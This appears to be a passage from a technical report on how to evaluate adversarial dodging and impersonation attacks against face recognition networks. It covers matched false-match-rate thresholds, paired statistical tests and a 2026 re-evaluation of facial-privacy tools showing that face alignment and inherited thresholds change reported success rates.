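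Giving each network its own equal-error threshold is better, but their false match rates (FMRs) can still differ. In *ReFace*, the FMR at that threshold is about 5% for RN-SF-1 and 7% for RN-DID-1, so the less accurate network gets the more lenient threshold, which helps it against dodging. In the running example, raising the FMR from 5% to 6.7% raises the attacked TMR from 44% to 50% with the same scores. The fairest method is to set both thresholds at the same FMR, using the same clean impostor pairs.

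A defence may also make a network harder to fool by making it worse at recognizing ordinary photographs, so researchers should report its clean accuracy alongside any gain in robustness. The next table gives results from *RobFR*. The last column is the median smallest change, in brightness steps per pixel, that an attack needed for dodging when it refined the image over 20 rounds.

| Networks | Clean accuracy on LFW | Median smallest change |
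|---|---|---|
| 15 ordinary networks | 98.2–99.7% | 1.1–1.8 |
| Defence by JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.8 |
| Standard adversarial training | 91.3% | 10.3 |
| Adversarial training with the AM-Softmax loss | 85.0% | 9.9 |

Attacking a network with standard adversarial training takes a change six to ten times larger than attacking an ordinary network. But the defended network makes about 520 errors on LFW's 6,000 clean pairs, while an ordinary network with 99.6% accuracy makes 24. Whether the added robustness is worth the extra errors depends on how often the operator expects attacks. The AM-Softmax version is worse than standard adversarial training in both columns, so these results give no reason to prefer it.

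### Paired comparisons

Researchers should use the same pairs, probes and galleries in the clean and attacked tests. Otherwise, part of the difference in results may come from one test having easier photographs or fewer lookalikes. Using the same trials also makes a small difference easier to detect, as long as the analysis matches each trial's clean result with its attacked result.

McNemar's test is a standard way to do this. Suppose two networks judge the same 500 attacked genuine pairs, each at its own threshold:

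| | Network B right | Network B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Network A right** | 300 | 40 |
| **Network A wrong** | 20 | 140 |

Network A is right on 340 pairs (68%) and B on 320 (64%). The test uses only the 60 pairs on which one network is right and the other wrong, because the other 440 don't show which is better. A is right on 40 of the 60 and B on 20. If the networks were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B, and the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be 1.3%. This is fairly strong evidence that A is better.

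An interval shows how large the difference might be. If b and c are the two disagreement counts and n is the number of pairs, the standard error of the paired difference is approximately

√[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / √n

In this example, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval around the 4-point difference runs from about 1 to 7 points. If the researchers treated the results as coming from two separate sets of 500 pairs, they would get a standard error of 3 points and an interval from −2 to 10, and might wrongly conclude that the test had found no difference.

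The same kind of table can compare one network before and after an attack, with "clean" and "attacked" in place of A and B. Publishing its four counts would let readers calculate the absolute drop, the relative drop and the conditional success rate.

Both the test and the formula assume independent trials, so if the 500 pairs came from only 50 people, resampling by person would give a more reliable interval for the paired difference.

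Parlayıcı and colleagues use both methods to compare two ways of processing the same protected photographs. They resample the differences between paired results rather than each condition separately, and they apply McNemar's test to each target network individually. An average over several networks can hide the absence of an effect on one of them. If the attack success rate changes by 20 points on three networks and by 0 on the fourth, the average change is still 15 points.

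### When the system finds no face

An attack sometimes prevents the system from finding a face at all, so there is no similarity score. Parlayıcı and colleagues count this as successful protection, on the grounds that a system can't match a face it can't find. Suppose that in a dodging test of 1,000 photographs, the system finds no face in 50 and rejects 600 of the other 950. The attack success rate could be:

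- 65% if an undetected face counts as a success;
- 63.2% if researchers leave those photographs out;
- 60% if it counts as a failure.

For dodging, the first rule makes the most sense if the system ignores photographs without a face. It makes less sense at a staffed border gate, where an officer would ask the traveller to try again. For impersonation, an undetected face should normally count as a failed attack, because the system doesn't accept the attacker.

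Researchers should apply the same rule for undetected faces to clean and attacked photographs. If the system finds no face in 40 of 1,000 clean photographs and in 50 of the attacked versions, the attack probably caused only about 10 of the 50 failures. AUC requires a score for every pair, so researchers have to give pairs with an undetected face the lowest possible score or leave them out. A separate count of undetected faces lets readers see how much of an attack's effect comes from the detector and how much from the recognition network.

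### Weak attacks

These precautions are of little use if the attack is weak. A better attack within the same limits might fool a system that the tested attack did not, so measured robustness is only an upper bound on true robustness. If the attack in the running example were half as strong, lowering genuine scores by 0.9 instead of 1.79, the network would appear to keep an AUC of 0.95 instead of 0.86, an accuracy of 86% instead of 70%, and a rank-1 accuracy of 46% instead of 18% in a gallery of 100.

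Each comparison also has to allow the attacker the same amount of change to the image. LowKey penalizes visible changes instead of setting a fixed pixel limit. When Cherepanova and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.05 to 0.08, Amazon's rank-50 accuracy on protected people rose from 2.4% to 17.2%.

A weak attack is especially misleading when it fails against one system and not another. In *RobFR*, JPEG compression looked like a good defence against FGSM, a simple attack that changes the image in a single step. The median change needed for dodging, measured as a root-mean-square over all pixel values, was 2.46 with JPEG compression and 1.53 for the best network with no defence. Against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, the median with JPEG compression was 0.75, within the range of 0.54 to 0.85 for networks with no defence. Standard adversarial training held up better, with medians of 4.14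 against FGSM and 2.06 against Carlini–Wagner.

Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers must design attacks for the particular defence they are testing, and assume that the attacker knows how it works. Running existing attacks with their default settings isn't enough. In the LowKey paper, Cherepanova and colleagues defended networks by blurring photographs before recognition. The defended networks had a rank-1 accuracy of 13% to 23% on protected people when the attack ignored the blur, and 1% or less when it took the blur into account. Blurring also lowered clean rank-1 accuracy from about 96% to between 84% and 90%. The winner of the 2025 competition used blurring too, and its scores probably overstate how well it would resist an attacker who knew about the blur.

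Researchers testing image classifiers can start with AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that needs no tuning. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark in that field. Face researchers can't always use such tools unchanged, because a face recognition network produces an embedding instead of a score for each class. For this reason, Yang and colleagues had to write a new objective for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

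*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way to check whether an attack is strong enough. Researchers copy the defence as closely as possible, but change the copy so that an adversarial image is known to exist within the permitted limit. They then run the same attack on the copy. If the attack can't find an adversarial image there, its failure against the original is not good evidence of robustness.

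## A 2026 re-evaluation of facial-privacy attacks: wrong input, wrong threshold

Developers of tools that protect photographs from face recognition often report success rates above 90%, even against networks they did not use to prepare the images. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı and colleagues accept these measurements but argue that such rates don't show how well the tools would work against a real system. They object to the input that researchers give the network, to the thresholds, and to the use of success rates to measure how much the input matters. The paper is a 2026 preprint, and nobody seems to have published a reply or an independent replication yet.

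### How thirteen methods prepared their photographs

Parlayıcı and colleagues surveyed thirteen privacy methods published between 2021 and 2026. They read the evaluation code for ten. For the other three, whose developers had released no evaluation code, they relied on the attack code or the paper.

Only one of the thirteen evaluations, for a 2021 method called TIP-IM, detected, aligned and cropped each face as a working system normally would. Seven resized the whole photograph, including the background, to the network's input size, although one of these started from already-aligned photographs. Four cropped the photograph to a face detector's box without aligning the face, and one paper doesn't document its procedure. One group used the detector's box to test impersonation and the whole photograph to test dodging.

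These differences make published numbers hard to compare. Two later papers tested AMT-GAN on the same dataset with the same stated thresholds. On one network, they reported success rates of 77.0% and 53.3%, and neither explains the choice that caused the gap. *SIDeR* (2026), which presents a privacy method outside the survey, uses the same style of evaluation. It reports average success rates on four pretrained networks, so readers need to know its front end and thresholds too.

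### The same files, aligned and cropped

To measure the effect of the front end, Parlayıcı and colleagues scored each finished protected photograph twice, once as a resized whole image and once as an aligned crop. They compared each photograph with its unaltered original, processed in the same way. They set a separate threshold for each pairing of front end and network, at a false match rate (FMR) of 1% on 500 clean photographs.

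They mainly used two attacks. MI-FGSM, a standard transfer attack, could here change every pixel value by up to 16 brightness steps. SSM-Attack, their own method, concentrates the changes on the face. The table shows dodging success, averaged over four networks, on 1,000 photographs from the FFHQ collection and 150 from CelebA-HQ.

| Attack | Photographs | Whole image | Aligned crop |
|---|---|---|---|
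| MI-FGSM | FFHQ | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| SSM-Attack | FFHQ | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| MI-FGSM | CelebA-HQ | 72.3% | 34.3% |
| SSM-Attack | CelebA-HQ | 97.8% | 89.3% |

On FFHQ, MI-FGSM loses 56% of its measured success and SSM-Attack loses 7%. The 56% is partly due to FaceNet, one of the networks used to make the attack images, having received the wrong kind of input normalization. When Parlayıcı and colleagues made new images with each network's own normalization, MI-FGSM lost 36%.

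The loss was larger on three newer networks that were not used to prepare the images. MI-FGSM's success fell from 40.9% to 1.9%, and SSM-Attack's from 75.5% to 35.1%. With the new MI-FGSM images, the loss on these networks was still between 71% and 93%. The size of the loss therefore varies widely, but MI-FGSM's success consistently falls.

Replacing the face detector made little difference once the faces were aligned, with success rates of 25.2% for MI-FGSM and 84.5% for SSM-Attack on FFHQ. Alignment puts the face in nearly the same position whichever detector finds it. Croft and colleagues, who tested seven detectors, had found that changing the detector could lower success by up to 78 percentage points. They cropped each detector's box without a separate alignment step, so differences between the boxes reached the network.

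### Why alignment weakens an attack

Parlayıcı and colleagues added the steps of the aligned front end one at a time, setting a new threshold each time. Changing how the image was resampled to the network's input size weakened the attacks most, lowering MI-FGSM by 26.6 percentage points and SSM-Attack by 9.5. Cropping alone, which can remove part of the alteration, lowered them by only 4.7 and 0.4 points. Rotation had little effect.

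The whole-image test shrinks a photograph from 256 to 112 pixels across. The aligned crop shrinks a region about 199 pixels across to the same size, so the network receives a face 1.28 times larger, sampled at different positions. As a simplified example of why the positions matter, suppose an attack changes successive pixels by 16, 0, 16 and 0 steps, and the front end keeps every second pixel. It keeps the full alteration if it starts from the first pixel and none of it if it starts from the second.

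Moving the sampling positions by half an output pixel, with the scale and crop unchanged, reduced MI-FGSM's success on one network from 66.0% to 10.5%. SSM-Attack, which makes smoother changes, lost at most 3.5 points on any network from the same shift. It was sensitive to scale instead, and its success fell steadily as the face became larger. Croft and colleagues found that the choice of interpolation formula hardly mattered, which is consistent with these results because they kept the region and scale the same when they compared formulas.

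If the cause is a mismatch in resampling, an attacker who accounts for alignment when preparing the images should avoid most of the loss. Parlayıcı and colleagues did this by including the alignment step in the calculation that chooses the pixel changes, as LowKey's developers had done. On aligned crops from FFHQ, MI-FGSM's success rate rose from 24.4% to 74.6%, and SSM-Attack's from 86.0% to 98.2%. Random rescaling during preparation, without alignment, gave SSM-Attack about half of its gain.

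The 24.4% is therefore a fair estimate of how little the original files protect people, but it overstates how robust the networks are, because an attacker with the same pixel limit can do three times as well.

### Four thresholds from 2021

Ten of the thirteen methods used the same four thresholds, one for each of four standard networks. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced them to code published in July 2021 for a method called Adv-Makeup. The numbers reappear to six decimal places in the code of seven later methods, most recently in 2025. A label in the original code gives their false match rate as 1%, but none of the papers explains how the thresholds were calculated.

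The table compares the inherited thresholds with ones that give an FMR of 1% on clean FFHQ photographs. The last two columns show the FMR that the inherited thresholds produce.

| Network | Inherited threshold | 1% threshold, aligned | 1% threshold, whole image | FMR, aligned | FMR, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.8% | 3.7% |
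| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.8% | 5.4% |

The inherited thresholds are roughly right for aligned crops and too low for whole images. Parlayıcı and colleagues attribute the whole-image problem to similar backgrounds and framing, which raise the similarity scores between photographs of different people. FaceNet is a partial exception because its threshold is too low for both kinds of input.

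FFHQ doesn't identify the people in its photographs, so some of these "impostor" pairs could show the same person. A second calibration avoided this problem by using one CelebA-HQ photograph of each of 500 named people. The inherited thresholds accepted between 1.5% and 8.9% of impostor pairs on whole images, compared with 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned crops.

A threshold that is too low accepts too many pairs, so it understates the success rate of dodging attacks and overstates that of impersonation attacks. If MobileFace gives an attacked whole-image pair a score of 0.35, the inherited threshold of 0.302 accepts the pair, which counts as a failure for a dodging attack and a success for an impersonation attack. The correct threshold of 0.402 rejects the pair, which reverses both outcomes.

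For dodging, the inherited thresholds understated attack success on whole images, so alignment appeared to reduce success by less than it did. On FFHQ, the apparent drop was 19.3 points instead of 30.5 for MI-FGSM, and 3.2 instead of 6.9 for SSM-Attack.

For impersonation, they created most of an apparent loss. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting Facial Privacy*, introduced AMT-GAN, which digitally adds makeup to a photograph so that a recognition system mistakes the person for a chosen target. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran the released method on 149 photographs and scored the results with both sets of thresholds:

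| Thresholds | Impersonation success, whole image | Impersonation success, aligned crop |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | 30.2% | 17.4% |
| Set for each front end | 14.1% | 12.8% |

Correcting the threshold more than halves AMT-GAN's success on whole, unaligned images. Alignment appears to lower the method's success by 12.8 points with the inherited thresholds, but by only 1.3 points with the corrected ones (95% interval from a 4.2-point loss to a 1.5-point gain). Alignment therefore had no clear effect of its own on this impersonation attack.

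Cropping the detector's box produced a higher FMR than using whole images on the three newer networks, although Parlayıcı and colleagues had predicted that its results would fall between those for aligned crops and whole images. When they applied thresholds from aligned crops, the FMR rose from 1% to between 2.6% and 8.9% on detector boxes, compared with 1.3% to 2.7% on whole images.

Results from Croft and colleagues also suggest how much a threshold can affect a success rate. They prepared LowKey images for one detector and tested them with others. With two of these, OpenCV and MediaPipe, the altered photographs had almost the same average cosine similarity to other photographs of the same person (0.36 and 0.37), but dodging success was 22% with OpenCV and 84% with MediaPipe. They set a separate threshold for each detector, at an FMR of 5%, and the difference between thresholds is the most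 likely reason for the gap.

### The paired cosine shift

Even with correct thresholds, the change in success rate can understate how much the front end matters. If an attack almost never works on whole images, its success rate can't fall much. If it pushes scores far below the threshold, they can rise considerably without reaching it, so the success rate barely changes.

Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore compare the cosines directly. They start with the margin by which a dodging attack succeeds, which is the threshold minus the score. Let t_w and s_w be the threshold and score for the whole image, and t_a and s_a those for the aligned crop. Then

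change in margin = (t_a − s_a) − (t_w − s_w) = (t_a − t_w) − (s_a − s_w)

An unaltered photograph compared with itself has a cosine of 1 under both front ends, so its margin changes by t_a − t_w. This part has nothing to do with the attack. Subtracting it gives

paired cosine shift = s_w − s_a

and both thresholds have disappeared. A negative shift means that the altered photograph is more similar to its original after alignment, so the whole-image test overstated the protection.

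For example, IR152's thresholds are 0.202 for whole images and 0.179 for aligned crops. Suppose an altered photograph has a cosine of 0.15 as a whole image and 0.20 as an aligned crop. Its margin falls by 0.073, from 0.052 to −0.021, so the attack stops working. The lower threshold accounts for 0.023 of that fall, and the higher cosine accounts for the other 0.050, so the shift is −0.050.

The next table shows both measures for MI-FGSM at six pixel limits. These results come from a separate run on 300 FFHQ photographs, so the success rates differ slightly from those above.

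| Pixel limit (steps) | Success, whole image | Change in success after alignment | Average cosine shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% | −2.7 points | −0.030 |
| 12 | 25.2% | −11.0 points | −0.037 |
| 16 | 59.6% | −22.2 points | −0.037 |
| 21 | 84.5% | −20.1 points | −0.034 |
| 26 | 93.2% | −10.7 points | −0.032 |
| 32 | 96.3% | −5.2 points | −0.028 |

Alignment shifts the cosine scores by a similar amount at every limit, with the largest shift only 1.34 times the smallest. The largest change in success is 8.2 times the smallest because the shift moves many photographs across the threshold when their scores are close to it, and few when they are far away.

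Converting the shift into an error rate requires a threshold and a distribution of scores. The average shift is −0.037 at limits of both 12 and 16 steps, but the attack's success rate falls by 11.0 points at one limit and 22.2 at the other. Someone deciding whether to rely on a privacy tool needs the success rate. The shift is more useful for studying how the front end affects an attack.

The derivation also requires comparing each altered photograph with its own original. If the reference were another photograph of the same person, even an unaltered pair would score below 1, and its score might differ between the two front ends. Researchers would then have to subtract that difference as well.

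Averaging over the four networks can also hide large effects in opposite directions. For SSM-Attack on FFHQ, the average shift is +0.136 on MobileFace and −0.099, −0.060 and −0.030 on the other three networks, but only −0.013 over all four. Across three datasets and two attacks, MobileFace's shift was positive in five of six cases, while the other three networks usually had negative shifts.

A likely reason is that MobileFace gives strangers much higher scores on whole images (0.090 on average) than on aligned crops (0.018), a larger difference than for the other networks. An attack therefore can't lower whole-image scores as far. When Parlayıcı and colleagues adjusted for the mean and spread of impostor scores, about half of the anomaly disappeared for these two attacks. The thresholds cancel in the formula, but the difference between the score distributions can still affect the result.

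### TIP-IM moves up

The front end can also change which attack looks best. *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks* (2020) introduced TIP-IM as protection against realistic identification systems and included a test on a gallery of more than 50,000 images. TIP-IM prepares its changes on the aligned crop and pastes them back into the photograph. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore predicted, before testing it, that TIP-IM would do worse on whole images than on aligned crops.

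The table compares their run of TIP-IM with MI-FGSM and two of its variants, TI-FGSM and DI-FGSM, on 300 photographs.

| Attack | Dodging success, whole image | Dodging success, aligned crop |
|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | 75.1% | 64.3% |
| TI-FGSM | 64.7% | 46.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 60.2% | 38.3% |
| TIP-IM | 17.8% | 42.9% |

On whole images, TIP-IM is last by 42 points. On aligned crops, it does slightly better than MI-FGSM and comes close to TI-FGSM. TIP-IM had a stricter pixel limit in this test (12 steps instead of 16), but it ran for 100 rounds instead of 50.

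With the limit and number of rounds matched, TIP-IM's average cosine shift was +0.184, while the other three averaged between −0.046 and +0.006. TIP-IM still did more computation because it considers ten possible target faces in each round.

The aligned column is the better guide to how these particular files would fare against a deployed system. It doesn't show which algorithm is best, because only TIP-IM's images were prepared with alignment. MI-FGSM's success tripled earlier when its images were prepared that way, which suggests that the order could change again if the other three were too.

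### Other photographs of the same person

Parlayıcı and colleagues also tested 142 people from CelebA-HQ, comparing each with a gallery of one to nine other photographs of the same person. Dodging succeeded only if none of the gallery photographs matched. They raised the threshold for larger galleries to keep the FMR at 1%. For IR152 on whole images, the threshold was 0.228 with one gallery photograph and 0.322 with nine.

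MI-FGSM succeeded in 92.1% of cases on whole images, and its success rate fell by 27.5 points after alignment. SSM-Attack succeeded every time on whole images and lost only 4.0 points, but an attack with a 100% success rate may be clearing the threshold by a wide margin. At a more lenient threshold, with an FMR of 10%, SSM-Attack started at 98.2% and lost 11.1 points. The effect of the front end therefore doesn't depend on using the original photograph as the reference. The test still involves only one person's photographs at a time, so it doesn't measure rank-1 accuracy in a gallery of many people, which LowKey's developers did measure.

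### Two commercial services

Parlayıcı and colleagues also sent about 100 photographs to Face++ and Amazon Rekognition, two commercial services whose front ends they could not inspect. The table compares dodging success on these services with the laboratory results for IR152. "Adapted" means the attack took alignment into account.

| Attack | Laboratory, whole image | Laboratory, aligned crop | Face++ | Amazon |
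|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72% | 13% | 13% | 8% |
| MI-FGSM, adapted | 76% | 65% | 57% | 54% |
| SSM-Attack | 100% | 72% | 62% | 18% |
| SSM-Attack, adapted | 99% | 99% | 89% | 74% |

The aligned laboratory test predicted the Face++ results fairly well, with an average error of 7 points compared with 32 for the whole-image test. Both tests were much less accurate for Amazon, with average errors of 24 and 48 points. The services also use different recognition networks, so the front end can't account for all of these errors. Comparing ordinary and adapted attacks is more informative because each service processed both in the same way. Adapting the attack raised its success rate by 27 to 56 points.

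Amazon's results also depend on the threshold, which the test could not determine. None of 300 unaltered impostor pairs scored above 10 on the service's scale of 0 to 100, so any threshold from 10 to 90 was consistent with an FMR of 1% or less. Over that range, the success rate of the ordinary SSM-Attack varied from 7% to 32%. The table uses 80, the value that Amazon documents for a match.

### Which published results need correcting

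Parlayıcı and colleagues re-scored only three of the survey's thirteen methods, TIP-IM and the makeup methods AMT-GAN and DiffAM. The clearest evidence that alignment weakens dodging comes from general-purpose attacks and from SSM-Attack. Papers on privacy tools usually report impersonation success as their main result, so the dodging losses can't simply be subtracted from those numbers.

DiffAM shows how hard it can be to correct a published result. When Parlayıcı and colleagues reran it, its impersonation success on whole images was 31.6% with the inherited thresholds and 14.7% with corrected ones. Aligning the faces then raised the corrected figure by 8.1 points, mostly because of MobileFace. However, the DiffAM paper had reported 75.8% with the inherited thresholds, far above the 31.6% in the new run. DiffAM's own scoring code gave 30.8% on the new images, so the discrepancy must come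 from how the images were made.

The published DiffAM results are averages over five makeup styles, while the released code uses one by default. For one target person, averaging over all five raised success only from 33.8% to 40.0%. On one network, changing the style alone could move the result from 49% to 81%. Until someone explains the rest of the gap, the corrected 14.7% applies to these reproduced images and can't replace the published 75.8%.

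SSM-Attack's developers also designed the re-evaluation, in which SSM-Attack loses much less than MI-FGSM. They disclose this and note that their separate paper on SSM-Attack used the same whole-image test and inherited thresholds that they now criticize. The case against whole-image testing doesn't depend on SSM-Attack, since MI-FGSM shows a larger effect, but SSM-Attack's apparent advantage over other attacks needs confirmation from an independent group.
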